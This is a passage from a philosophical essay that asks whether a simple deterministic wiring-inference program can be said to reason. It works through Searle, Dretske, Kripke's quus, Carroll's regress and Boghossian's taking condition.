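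Lockie's argument is stronger when applied to what people do before they reach a conclusion. They decide whether to look for more evidence, whether to check a calculation and when to stop, and we criticise them for doing these things badly. Ben might deserve some blame for not looking at the calendar, but nobody blames the program for an out-of-date list of facts. If being justified means deserving credit for one's thinking, a program that merely derives correct conclusions may not be justified in anything, and it is not a counterexample to Lockie. His argument then depends on two disputed claims, that justification is a matter of obligation, and that people have obligations only if they could have acted differently in exactly the same circumstances. It fits the reading of Epicurus's remark that treats criticism as blame, but it does not show that determinism prevents anyone from drawing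 a conclusion from premises.

### Whether chance or free choice would help

The philosopher Alexander Pruss doubts that determinism makes reasoning untrustworthy. He considers the argument that determinism is false because it is irrational to trust determined thinking but not irrational to trust our own. Dogs, he points out, plausibly lack undetermined free will even if people have it. Yet it seems at least as reasonable to trust a dog's judgement that there is an intruder as to trust a person's, and finding out whether the dog's thinking is determined would make no difference. He sees no reason to treat our own thinking differently.

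One reader of Pruss's post objected that a dog only responds to sounds and smells, while philosophers try to reach abstract truths. Because philosophers constantly disagree, the reader argued, any deterministic mechanism that produces their opinions must be a poor one. The reply was that adding indeterminism would not make philosophy look any more reliable. The disagreement is evidence that something goes wrong, but it exists whether or not determinism is true. Another reader suggested asking how likely our faculties are to be reliable if determinism is true. The reply was that there seems to be no reason to give a different probability if determinism is false.

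If chance affects only the order in which the wiring program takes items from the agenda, the final set of conclusions is the same. If each rule instead has a 1 per cent chance of failing to fire when it is ready, the program remains sound, but it misses the conclusion lit_l2 about 4 per cent of the time, because four rules must fire to derive it (1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.04). If a rule could also fire by chance before all its conditions were known, the program would sometimes derive that the light is on when the switch is down.

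Random choices can help a program search for a proof. A simple backward-chaining program may alternate forever between trying to prove that w3 is live and trying to prove that w4 is live. If another rule derives live_w3 from live_w5 and ok_cb1, a program that chose rules at random would eventually try that rule and leave the loop. But a deterministic program that recorded the goals it had already tried would also leave the loop. Either program's answer is trustworthy because each step is sound.

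Free choice does not make any step of an inference more reliable. Suppose a person works through the eight clauses on paper and freely decides whether to write down each conclusion. If she writes down exactly what follows, her list will match the program's. If she leaves out a conclusion that follows, her list will be incomplete, and if she adds one that does not follow, it may be false. Her freedom might still give her credit for the result or let her decide which question to work on.

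### What the remaining arguments require

*The Argument from Reason* (Reppert, 1998) lists conditions that people take for granted when they try to persuade someone with an argument. Accepting one statement must be able to help cause a person to accept another, and the same person must exist throughout the inference. The program has a counterpart to each, since stored clauses cause it to store new ones, and its counts and record last from the first step to the eighth. But people must also understand what the sentences mean and understand the laws of logic, and this understanding must help bring about the conclusion. The program has no obvious counterpart to these conditions.

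Nothing in this list concerns determinism. A machine that works partly by chance could lack a grasp of meaning just as easily as a deterministic one, and showing that a deterministic process must lack it would take a separate argument. The program therefore refutes the broad reading of Lewis's 1947 rule, Jordan's claim about congruence, and Eccles's claim about automatic responses, as far as these concern validity and dependence. It does not refute Lewis's later demand that a ground be *seen* to be a ground, because that demand is part of the understanding requirement. Nor does it refute the arguments of Lockie and of Boyle and his colleagues as arguments about obligation, which validity and dependence do not involve.

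Reppert thinks that computers prove little about whether physical causes alone can produce reasoning, because people who could already reason built them to model their own thought. He does agree with Anscombe that an event can have several compatible explanations. For example, a can may be on a shelf because someone put it there, because of gravity, and because it is a cylinder rather than a ball.

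## Whether the logic belongs to the program or to its makers and users

Reppert's complaint that people built computers to model their own thought appeared earlier, and more fully, in Popper's *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*. Most of the essay is a dialogue between a physicalist, who believes that only physical things exist, and an interactionist, who believes that minds and abstract things such as the laws of logic also exist and affect the physical world. The interactionist accepts that a computer can work by physics and logic at once. But he says it obeys logic because human minds designed it to, using a great deal of logical and mathematical theory.

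The physicalist answers that brains have had something like designers too. Natural selection adapted them to their surroundings, success and failure trained them further, and a teacher works on a pupil "somewhat like a designer who works on a computer".

In *The computer objection* (2007), Reppert quotes the Christian philosopher William Hasker, who wrote that a computer extends the rationality of its designers and users and is no more an independent source of rational insight than a television is of news and entertainment. Reppert applies this to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programming team included the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Reppert argues that the victory had purely physical causes only if the programmers' thoughts did, and whether they did is the point in dispute.

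The comparison with a television is misleading in one respect. A television can show only what someone has already put in front of a camera, but Deep Blue chose moves that its programmers had not chosen in advance. The wiring program is much simpler, but an electrician who gave it two thousand clauses about a hospital could learn something that neither she nor the programmer had worked out, even though she supplied the premises and the programmer supplied the method. Hasker could still say that only people see why the method is a good one. That may be true, but it concerns the understanding requirement.

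### Where a mechanism came from and what it does

The historian Richard Carrier (2004), in *Critical Review of Victor Reppert's Defense of the Argument from Reason*, replies that although people make computers, this does not show that only people could. He writes that naturalists offer computers as examples of machines that deduce conclusions from premises, not as examples of conscious insight. He thinks natural selection made such machines when it made brains. For example, a pigeon can learn that a particular symbol indicates food, and Carrier thinks its brain runs a simple inductive procedure that no engineer installed.

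Reppert had written that a computer's inference is correct only as people perceive it, not as the computer does. Carrier answers that brains have to get things right whether or not anyone is watching. If an animal's brain reached the truth no more often than chance, the animal would respond badly to its surroundings and could not learn. In a later summary, Carrier adds that the same transistors can produce nonsense if connected at random or carry out a rule of logic if connected in the right way. No single transistor is rational, so the difference must come from how they are arranged.

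Reppert disputes Carrier's answer to the historical question of whether natural selection favoured logical brains, but whether the program performs inference does not depend on the answer. Suppose lightning struck some sand and happened to fuse it into an exact copy of the wiring chip. The copy would give the same output as the factory's chip for every list of facts, including lists with a premise deleted. If the factory's chip meets the requirements of validity and dependence, so does the copy.

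The Secular Web's *Causes and Reasons* (2024) defends naturalism but concedes part of Reppert's case. If people have non-physical minds, then the computers they design indirectly have a non-physical explanation too, so pointing to computers cannot refute someone who believes in such minds. This concession seems right, but it matters less to whether a deterministic process can infer, because a program can run without any involvement from its engineer's mind, physical or not.

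Reppert's own example of an accidental machine is a pair of computers that appear from nowhere in the Gobi desert, in a world without chess, and go through the physical states of a game between two chess programs, Fritz and Shredder. He thinks they would not be playing chess, because nobody would be there to supply the context that makes those states a game.

Chess suits Reppert's purpose because its rules are conventions, but logic seems to depend less on convention. A published commentary on Reppert points out that reasoning can be purely formal. Even without knowing what the words mean, anyone can see that if flombs are always bloops, and bloops are always shimbs, then flombs are always shimbs. Likewise, a wiring chip formed by accident in the desert would still turn some patterns into others in a way that preserves truth, whatever the patterns stood for. But there would be no house for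 them to stand for. Reppert's better objection is therefore about meaning, and it applies to the factory's chip as well as the accidental one.

### The house and the program

The house goes through nearly the same steps as the program that describes it:

| In the house | In the program |
|---|---|
| Power from the street makes w5 live | live_outside leads to live_w5 |
| With cb1 on, w5 makes w3 live | live_w5 and ok_cb1 lead to live_w3 |
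| With s3 up, w3 makes w4 live | live_w3 and up_s3 lead to live_w4 |
| With a good bulb, w4 lights l2 | live_w4 and ok_l2 lead to lit_l2 |

If someone turns s3 down, the lamp goes out, just as deleting up_s3 stops the program from deriving lit_l2. The house therefore passes the deletion test. But nobody thinks a house infers that its lamp is lit, so a chain of causes that matches a rule of logic cannot be enough for inference.

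Unlike the house, the program can be wrong. When s3 is down and the program's list of facts is out of date, it still derives lit_l2, which is false. The house can break, but a dark lamp is not a false statement. Frances Egan's *How to think about mental content* quotes a passage in which Dretske argues that only a system that can misrepresent has, when it gets things right, "something approximating meaning".

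By this test, some natural likenesses do not count as representations. *Causes and Reasons* describes birds flying between two rocks in a desert while their shadows on the sand match them in size and speed. No one designed the match, and the essay offers it as evidence that brain states could correspond to things in the world without a designer. Reppert had compared such likenesses to a piece of pancake that happens to be shaped like Minnesota, which does not make it a map of Minnesota. If a ridge in the sand stretched a bird's shadow, the stretched shadow would be a mistake only if it had the job of showing how big the bird is.

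The program can make mistakes only because someone has decided what its symbols stand for. Suppose a baker copies the file and uses live_outside to mean that the flour has arrived, live_w5 to mean that it is in the kitchen, ok_cb1 to mean that the mixer works, and so on, with lit_l2 meaning that there is bread for sale. On a morning when the lamp is off and there is bread for sale, the electrician's copy and the baker's copy both derive lit_l2. The electrician's conclusion is false and the baker's is true, although the two machines do the same thing.

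Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", and they say that the program's intentionality is *derived* because it comes from its users. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, gives the example of an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only because people made it for their own use. It would still be a tool if someone loaded it into a computer that answers typed questions. The objection to the program is that real inference needs thoughts like those of humans, which do not get their meaning from a user.

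### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gave the best-known argument for this objection. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a set of instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man finds the characters by their shapes, follows the instructions and passes out other characters, and his answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He does not understand a word of them. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's conclusion that no digital computer understands Chinese just by running the same program, since "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have". The underlying argument is short:

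1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they deal with symbols only as shapes.
2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things.
3. Handling shapes is not by itself enough for having contents.
4. Therefore, running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

A clerk could run the wiring program in the man's situation, using cards with the eight clauses written in a language he cannot read and pebbles to keep the four counts. He would end with the right card without forming an opinion about any light, much like the copyist with the bakery argument.

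Soundness holds under every interpretation, so it cannot determine whether the program's symbols refer to the electrician's house or the baker's shop. Haugeland's remark that the semantics will take care of itself is correct once someone has chosen an interpretation, but it gives no basis for choosing one.

Searle's critics objected that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, instructions and cards. Searle replied that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head, and he would still understand no Chinese. The critics can insist that his head would then contain a second understander. It is hard to say what would settle this, and the case of the clerk does not help, because few people would claim that eight cards and some pebbles understand electricity.

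Searle denied only that running the right program is sufficient for understanding. He held that human intentionality is a product of causal features of the brain, so he accepted that a physical system can understand, and his argument does not rely on determinism. If he is right, the wiring program needs something more to meet the understanding requirement, but some deterministic machine that runs it might still meet it.

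### What the symbols are connected to

An engineer might supply the missing part by fitting a sensor to the switch. The sensor would add up_s3 to the list of facts whenever s3 goes up and remove it whenever s3 goes down. The position of the switch would then determine whether the symbol is on the list, without anyone typing it in.

Connections of this kind are part of what Dretske, in his lecture "Machines and the Mental" (1985), found missing in computers. As Larry Hauser explains it in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing* (1993), a person's belief that dogs are animals is linked to the sights and sounds of actual dogs, while a program may store the same information only as a line of text. Hauser thinks this demands too much. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, used words for colours and sounds in her books, and it would be absurd to say that those words meant nothing to her.

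A symbol can also be causally connected to things it doesn't mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that a certain mental symbol may be caused by dogs or by a blow to the head, but should mean "dog" and not "blow to the head". Similarly, damp in the sensor might add up_s3 while the switch is down. If up_s3 meant "whatever sets off the sensor", it would mean that the switch is up or the sensor is damp, and it could never be false. One remedy is to say that the sensor's function is to detect the switch, and that damp makes it fail.

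Dretske held that a reliable connection between an internal state and what it indicates is not enough for belief. Ansgar Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* ("Understanding meaning as a mark of the mental") discusses Dretske's example of a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana in a suitcase. A state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is near, so in one sense it means that marijuana is near, and it makes the tail move. Dretske still denied that the dog believes there is marijuana in the suitcase, because "it isn't the fact that it means this that explains the tail movement". The program with a sensor also fails this standard, because it responds to the pattern of bits and not to what the pattern means.

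Dretske thought that in people, meaning itself can affect behavior. Doorbells have usually rung when someone was at the door, and this correlation gives the ring its meaning. A person's experience of the correlation changes which nerves respond when the bell rings, so the correlation helps explain why the person gets up.

Beckermann replied with the example of a dog called Hasso, whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. Hasso learns to run to the kitchen when he hears it. If the owner starts ringing the bell only when it is raining, the bell has a new meaning, but Hasso will still run to the kitchen. He is moved by the meaning he has come to associate with the bell, and Beckermann argued that the same is true of people. He also argued that animals can make such associations, so Dretske had drawn the line between people and animals in the wrong place.

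Beckermann seems right that a symbol's current meaning does not cause anything by itself, but Dretske's example still makes a useful point about the origin of the response. The rule "live_w4 if live_w3 and up_s3" is in the program because an electrician knew how the switch affected the wire. Suppose instead that a machine with sensors recorded a thousand evenings, found that w4 was live exactly when w3 was live and s3 was up, and added the rule itself. The correlation would then have produced the machine's rule as directly as the bell produced Hasso's habit, and the machine could still be deterministic. Dretske's objection therefore applies to programs whose rules someone typed in, but it is much weaker against programs that learn their rules from what the symbols stand for.

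### Whether a wall could run the program

The objection so far has allowed that the program handles symbols according to rules, but Searle later denied even this. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2002), the text of a 1990 address, he argued that nothing is a symbol except in relation to someone who treats it as one. A carburettor has to have certain physical effects, but a computer is anything to which people can suitably assign 0s and 1s, and its physics matters only as far as it allows the assignment. Searle concluded that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules must match the program's structure. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, describes a related proof by Hilary Putnam that every ordinary physical system open to its surroundings carries out every finite automaton, an abstract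 machine with a fixed, limited number of states.

The wiring program goes through nine states, the starting state and one after each of its eight steps. The molecules of a wall are never in exactly the same arrangement twice, so someone could record the wall's arrangement at nine successive seconds and label the first "start", the next "live_outside processed", and so on up to "lit_l2 derived". Under these labels, the wall goes through the same states as the program and counts as having derived that the light is lit.

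David Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, answered that a physical system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The labels on the wall match one run, but the program also determines what would happen in runs that never take place. If someone deletes up_s3, the program stops after five steps and returns no. To implement the program, the wall would need some change that counted as deleting up_s3, after which it would go through the six states of that shorter run and stop. The program's state also has separate parts, such as the agenda and the four counts, and each would need a corresponding part of the wall. The chip meets these conditions, but no one has reason to think the wall does. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, used an account of this kind to argue that Putnam's proof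 fails.

Curtis Brown objected that some of Chalmers's automata are still easy to find in any object if they are finite and take no input. This does not show that the wall runs the wiring program, because that program takes a list of clauses as input. Mark Bishop (2002), also criticizing Chalmers, denied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that what a system would have done in other circumstances can make the difference. He was asking whether computers could have experiences, and there the objection has some force, since it seems odd for a person's present pain to depend on parts of the brain that did nothing. It has little force for inference, because the dependence requirement is explicitly about what the reasoner would have concluded without the premises, so a wall that matches a single run does not meet it.

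Searle granted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but he thought the main problem would remain, because what counts as a 0 or a 1 would still depend on the observer. He was partly right. The chip's gate carries out "and" if a high voltage means true, but "or" if a low voltage means true. Shagrir likewise concludes that a single system can meet Chalmers's conditions for several automata at once. When a low voltage means true, the chip follows the two rules "live_w4 if live_w3" and "live_w4 if up_s3" instead of the original one, and it is sound and complete for them. The choice of reading changes which rules the chip follows, but unlike the wall, the chip follows logical rules under both readings.

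### Two functions that fit every run

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a harder problem about which rule something follows. He invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are less than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only added numbers less than 57 has given answers that fit plus and quus equally well. Kripke asked what fact about that person makes it true that she meant plus.

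James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, applied the problem to machines. He noted that two operations could always first differ at a point the machine will never reach. For instance, one might match addition for 10⁴⁰ years and then give answers that are one too high.

The same thing can be done to entailment. Suppose the computer that runs the wiring program has room for at most a billion clauses. Say that a list of clauses *quentails* a symbol in either of two circumstances:

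- the list has a billion clauses or fewer, and it entails the symbol;
- the list has more than a billion clauses, and the symbol occurs somewhere in it.

| Clauses in the list | Number | Entail lit_l2? | Quentail lit_l2? | Computer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original clauses | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same without up_s3 | 7 | No | No | No |
| The same with up_s9 in place of up_s3 | 8 | No | No | No |
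| All the wiring in a large country, including this house, without up_s3 | 2 billion | No | Yes | None, since the list does not fit |

Entailment and quentailment agree on every list the computer can hold, and so on all its actual and possible runs. But only entailment preserves truth, because quentailment would let someone conclude that any lamp mentioned in a long enough list was lit.

The program's steps are the right thing to examine, but examining them does not quite answer Kripke's objection. An engineer would say that the program obviously computes entailment, because no step compares the length of the list with a billion. But the actual computer would crash if it received two billion clauses. To say that the crash does not count and that a larger computer would continue in the same way, the engineer must already know which function the machine is supposed to compute. Ross quotes Kripke's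 remark that any physical object can be seen as "an imperfect realization of many machine programs".

Ross used this to argue that thinking is not wholly physical. Edward Feser (2013), in *Can machines beg the question?*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Formal thinking, such as adding or reasoning by modus ponens, is determinate, meaning that it has one definite form and no other.
2. No physical process is determinate.
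3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.
4. Machines are purely physical, so they do not engage in formal thinking.
5. People do engage in formal thinking, so people are not purely physical.

Ross's conclusion about machines would mean that the program does not reason by modus ponens. He held that reasoning in that form must preserve truth in every case that has the form, whereas what the machine does also fits forms that do not preserve truth. In his words, "the machine adds the way puppets walk". The program can still be useful, just as a flight simulator trains pilots although nobody in it is flying.

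The physicist Robert Oerter objected that the argument would apply equally to Hilda, a woman who can add, since the record of her sums fits as many functions as a machine's. Feser replied that this follows only if Hilda is purely physical, which Ross denies. Feser is right that the objection needs this assumption, but his reply makes the whole argument depend on the claim that human thinking is determinate. Richard Wein (2013), in *Purity of form and function*, sees no reason to accept that our reasoning needs the "pure forms" that Ross describes.

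Ross thought that nobody could coherently deny that people have determinate thoughts. To say that people only approximate addition, a person has to define addition, and defining it already takes a determinate thought. But two rules are enough to define addition, one giving x + 0 as x and the other giving x plus the number after y as the number after x + y. A computer can store those rules as easily as a person can learn them. If someone asks what makes the stored rules define addition and not some variant, the same question arises about the rules in the person's head. Ross's argument therefore raises no special difficulty for the program unless one already accepts that human thoughts have something that physical states lack. According to Ross, Kripke drew the opposite conclusion, that no fact determines whether either the person or the program is adding.

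The conclusion of this run, lit_l2, follows from the eight clauses whichever function the computer computes. The problem affects only the general claim that the machine's rule preserves truth, and even quentailment preserves truth for every list the machine can hold.

### What a faulty computer falls short of

In Popper's dialogue, an interactionist asks a physicalist, "If computers or brains may fail, what do they fall short of?" The physicalist suggests other computers or logic books, but these may also contain mistakes. He then suggests the principles that nearly all logicians are disposed to accept, and the interactionist asks whether logicians accept them because they are valid, or whether they are valid because logicians accept them. Finally, the physicalist proposes building a logical computer and defining logic as whatever it does, but that computer may break down. The interactionist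 concludes that the standard has to be abstract. Popper concluded that materialists cannot claim the support of rational argument.

If a chip's wire for live_w4 is stuck at a high voltage, the chip still computes some function perfectly, one in which the switch makes no difference. Calling the chip broken means comparing it with a standard that its voltages do not determine.

Popper's answer is incomplete. An abstract standard can explain why one argument is valid and another is not. But quentailment and the function that the faulty chip computes are as abstract as entailment, so abstractness alone cannot make entailment the standard for this particular machine. For a chip from a factory, its makers' purposes make entailment the standard, which is Hasker's point in another form.

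Accounts that ground meaning in history extend this to things that no one designed. Dennett's example is the coin detector in a drinks machine. If it accepts a fake, that counts as an error only because its makers wanted it to detect American quarters. Suppose the machine moves to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and material. If the local soft-drink franchise owner selected the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting one is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the device has changed. If the machine arrived by accident, its first response there means nothing.

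Dennett took this idea from the philosopher Ruth Millikan and applied it to people as well. Natural selection has no intentions, but it does select, so if a mechanism in the brain exists because it led our ancestors from true beliefs to other true beliefs, then that is its function, and it fails when it produces a fallacy. Searle, Fodor and Dretske rejected this extension because they thought there is always a fact about what a person really means, apart from any history of use that an interpreter might consult. Dennett denied this and thought human meaning is derived in much the same way as the coin detector's.

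Reppert, who defends the argument from reason, has endorsed Angus Menuge's argument that intentionality must have a designer, because it has the purpose of guiding behaviour and anything with a purpose must have a designer. According to the commentary on Reppert, he cannot accept this, since he does not think that anyone designed God's intentionality. Popper raised a better objection to accounts based on evolutionary history. A valid inference always preserves truth but need not preserve usefulness, since one can validly derive 1 = 1 from a very useful theory. Validity therefore cannot be defined as what helped our ancestors to survive. But a historical account can define validity in the usual way, as preserving truth in every case, and use history only to explain why a certain mechanism has the job of reaching valid conclusions.

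Evolutionary history does not completely solve Kripke's problem. None of our ancestors ever reasoned from a billion premises, so selection could not have favoured entailment over quentailment. Dennett could accept the remaining indeterminacy, since he did not believe in deeper facts about meaning. Anyone who finds it intolerable will want something like Ross's immaterial thoughts.

On the historical account, Reppert was right that computers that appeared in the desert by chance would not have states about chess or anything else. They would have no function, so nothing they did could be a mistake. The same is true of the chip made by lightning, which would meet the requirements of validity and dependence, but whose symbols would mean nothing until someone used it. This does not support Reppert's conclusion that reason must come from prior reason, because a history of selection could give a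 mechanism a function without any mind being involved.

### Hauser's thinking calculator

Hauser, by contrast, argued that even his pocket calculator, Cal, thinks. He reasoned that calculating is thinking and Cal calculates, so Cal thinks. Most people accept both premises but reject the conclusion, so Hauser looked for a sense of "calculates" that applies to people but not to Cal. He required that any test used to exclude Cal also be applied to people.

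Hauser argued that consciousness fails as a test because nobody can observe it in anyone else, yet we do not doubt that other people can add. The same reasoning applies to free will if the only evidence for it is the feeling of being free. The objection that Cal's numerals mean nothing to Cal is harder to answer. Dretske had argued in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986) that computers do not even do arithmetic, because they only manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numbers. Hauser replied that nobody sees or hears numbers, so connections to the world cannot matter much in their case, and that if the ability to count is enough of a connection, Cal can count key presses.

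This reply works better for Cal than for the wiring program. A calculator has contact with something it can count, but the program without a sensor has no contact with the house, and its symbols could easily be about something else, as the baker's copy shows. The program would have a better claim if it had sensors and a rule it had learned from them.

Hauser's last candidate was unity, the idea that a thing can calculate only if it can do many other mental things. He imagined a laptop called Sparky that runs Cal's procedure step by step. He wrote that it would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal does not, merely because Sparky could also run other programs. The same holds for the wiring program, since a computer that also played music would derive lit_l2 in the same sense.

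Hauser claimed only that Cal thinks in the ordinary, general sense, which covers any of many mental activities, and not that Cal is a conscious self. In his comments in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005), William Rapaport accepts this as a weak and unexciting sense of "think" but denies that calculators think in a stronger one. Carrier similarly distinguishes conscious insight from reasoning "in the simple sense", which he readily grants to machines. Hauser left his opponents to define the stronger sense. For inference at least, the obvious candidate is that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion.

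## Whether inferring requires seeing that the premises support the conclusion

C. S. Lewis held that a thought's grounds must both cause it and be *seen* to be its grounds. The forward-chaining program stores live_w3 and up_s3 and then adds live_w4, but none of its steps resembles noticing that the first two support the third. An obvious remedy is to have the program store this support relation too.

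### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895) shows what goes wrong with this remedy. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). He does not yet accept that if A and B are true, the two sides must be equal to each other (Z), and he challenges Achilles to make him accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant this hypothetical as a further premise, C. The Tortoise grants it, but then asks why he must accept Z. Achilles answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. This is another hypothetical, so Achilles adds it as D, and the next one as E. Months later they have reached a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

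The same thing can happen with one rule of the wiring example. Suppose a machine can store lines and print them, but has no instruction for using a rule:

```
A1   live_w3
A2   up_s3
B    live_w4 if live_w3 and up_s3
C    if A1, A2 and B are true, live_w4 is true
D    if A1, A2, B and C are true, live_w4 is true
```

Given the first three lines, the machine never adds live_w4. An engineer who thinks it lacks some information might add C and, when nothing happens, D. Both lines are true, but the first three already entail live_w4, so adding C and D makes the file longer without changing what follows from it.

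The forward-chaining program needs only the first three lines because it also has an instruction for applying rules. The program carries out this instruction rather than using it as a premise. Deleting line B would prevent this one conclusion, whereas removing the instruction would prevent every conclusion that depends on a rule.

An engineer could also write the instruction into the file, as the statement that a conclusion is true if some rule for it has only true conditions. A second program could then apply that statement to the rule about w4, but it would need its own instruction. Programmers sometimes stack programs this way, but the stack ends at gates whose outputs go high when their inputs do, and no stored statement makes the gates behave that way.

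In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles," the Tortoise accepts the premises but refuses to draw the conclusion, and Achilles keeps adding premises to persuade him. But the Tortoise lacks the practice of moving from premises to conclusions, which no premise can supply. The program has this practice, so Carroll's regress does not stop it from reaching conclusions. This does not prove that the program infers, because the wiring of a house also works without using premises, and it does not infer anything.

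### The taking condition

Ben had the premises about the bakery but never put them together. Vermaire (2024; printed in *Noûs* in 2025) describes Winifred, who remembers that it is Sunday and that the shops where she is do not sell liquor on Sundays, and then takes "the crucial further step" of forming a new belief based on those two. Philosophers disagree about what this step consists in.

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, argues that inference takes more than one belief causing another. He imagines a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he does not infer the second from the first. Drawing on the logician Gottlob Frege, Boghossian proposes what he calls the taking condition, that a thinker infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion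 and draw the conclusion for that reason.

He thinks this also explains why some inferences seem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but an ordinary person cannot infer it from them in one step, because without a proof nobody could take the axioms to support it. The wiring program would derive the theorem at once if it were given the axioms as a single symbol and a rule leading from that symbol to the theorem. But it would be using the rule as a second premise, much as a person might after hearing about the proof from a mathematician, whereas Boghossian's puzzle concerns someone who has only the axioms.

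It is hard to say what taking is. If it is a belief that one's premises justify one's conclusion, it seems too sophisticated for children. Boghossian describes Luke, who is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. Luke thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew is behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, but Luke may have no concept of a premise. If taking is instead the belief that "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion", that belief must not become a further premise, or Carroll's regress begins. Boghossian considers calling it a background belief, meaning one that the conclusion does not rest on. But a theory of inference has to explain what it is for a conclusion to rest on something.

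Boghossian therefore turned to rules. Someone who follows the rule "answer every email immediately" treats the arrival of an email as a reason to reply, so following a rule seems to include taking the premises to support the conclusion. But she applies the rule by inferring, from the rule and the fact that an email has arrived, that she must answer it now. If every inference consists in following a rule, and following a rule always requires an inference, nobody can begin to infer. In 2012 he concluded that following a rule is a basic notion that cannot be analysed, and suggested that reasoning might be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness is.

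By 2018 Boghossian thought the regress could be stopped. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he holds that the basic cases of taking come from intuition and not from earlier inferences. He also observes that a general intention can control behaviour without any inference. For example, a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to his left does not have to infer, when it does, that he should hit one.

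A stored rule controls the program in much the same way, since the program uses the counts to get from the general instruction to the particular conclusion. So if Boghossian's answer works, he can no longer use the regress to distinguish people from the program. He excludes machines for another reason. He says that in the kind of inference that matters to the theory of knowledge, the premises must be the thinker's reasons, the inference must be open to assessment as good or bad, and we must be able to hold the thinker responsible for it. We do not hold machines responsible for their reasoning, though we might hold their designers or users responsible.

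On this account, the wiring program does not infer, because it has no aim of finding out what follows, it takes nothing to support anything, and nobody blames it for its conclusions. But Boghossian acknowledges that he is stipulating which kind of inference interests him, and his account depends heavily on responsibility. He adds that a responsible thinker could have done otherwise. Like Lockie's argument about obligation, this condition seems to bear more on who deserves credit for a conclusion than on how anyone reaches it.

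### Rules that seem right

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, agrees that reasoning is following a rule, but thinks rule-following can be analysed. He thinks that to follow a rule is to act on a disposition both to act in a certain way and for that act to seem right in relation to the rule. If you say 125 when someone asks you to pick a number at random, your choice does not seem right in the way it would as an answer to "What is 68 plus 57?"

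Seeming right includes being open to correction and need not be a feeling. A person who answers "54" when asked for nine sixes can check by subtracting 6 from 60, and if the result weren't 54, the answer would stop seeming right, whereas nobody can check a random choice. The person also doesn't need to think about reasons. Someone who avoids the lines on a pavement as a game may think the game is silly and still notice when they step on a line.

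On this view, if a person is disposed to believe the conclusion when they believe the premises, and for this to seem right to them, they implicitly take the premises to support the conclusion as a result of that disposition. In *Recent Writings on Reasoning* (2021), Broome summarises a later paper's stronger claim that a belief linking the premises to the conclusion may accompany reasoning about what is true, but is not part of what makes the process reasoning.

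The wiring program has only the first part of Broome's disposition. It is disposed to add live_w4 after live_w3 and up_s3, but it never goes back to check. Running it again would reveal a temporary hardware fault but not a programming mistake, because the mistake would produce the same wrong answer each time.

Suppose an engineer adds Tantow's proof checker to the program, with an instruction to withdraw any conclusion the checker rejects. The program would then keep a conclusion only as long as it passed a check against a particular rule. Whether the conclusion would seem right to the program depends on what that attitude is. Broome writes that it "either consists in, or is manifested by, a complex disposition". If it consists in the disposition, the improved program comes close to reasoning. If the disposition only manifests the attitude, reasoning requires something more, and Broome does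 not say whether a machine could have it.

### Acting for reasons without thinking about them

A simpler way out of the regress is to drop the taking condition. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, supposes that some state of the thinker registers that the premises support the conclusion and controls the step. If the state's content is general, such as "any step of this form is allowed", the thinker would have to recognise the present step as one of that form, which seems to be another inference. If its content concerns only this step, the thinker would need a separate state for each of the endlessly many inferences of the same kind. People could hardly start out with all of these states, so they would have to derive each one from something general, which again requires an inference.

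Wright allows that a state might control a step without any further inference. But then the mind makes at least one rational move without first taking it to be a good one, and he sees no reason why inference itself can't be such a move. This creates a difficulty for Boghossian's tennis player example, which shows how taking could guide an inference only by describing a well-guided movement that doesn't need any taking of its own.

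Wright replaces the taking condition with what he calls the Simple Proposal. Under it, a thinker infers a conclusion from premises when they accept the premises and come to accept the conclusion for the reason that they accept the premises. Accepting the premises must be their whole reason. Someone who comes to believe in God because it is a good bet, as in Pascal's Wager, has not inferred that God exists, since a desire is among their reasons.

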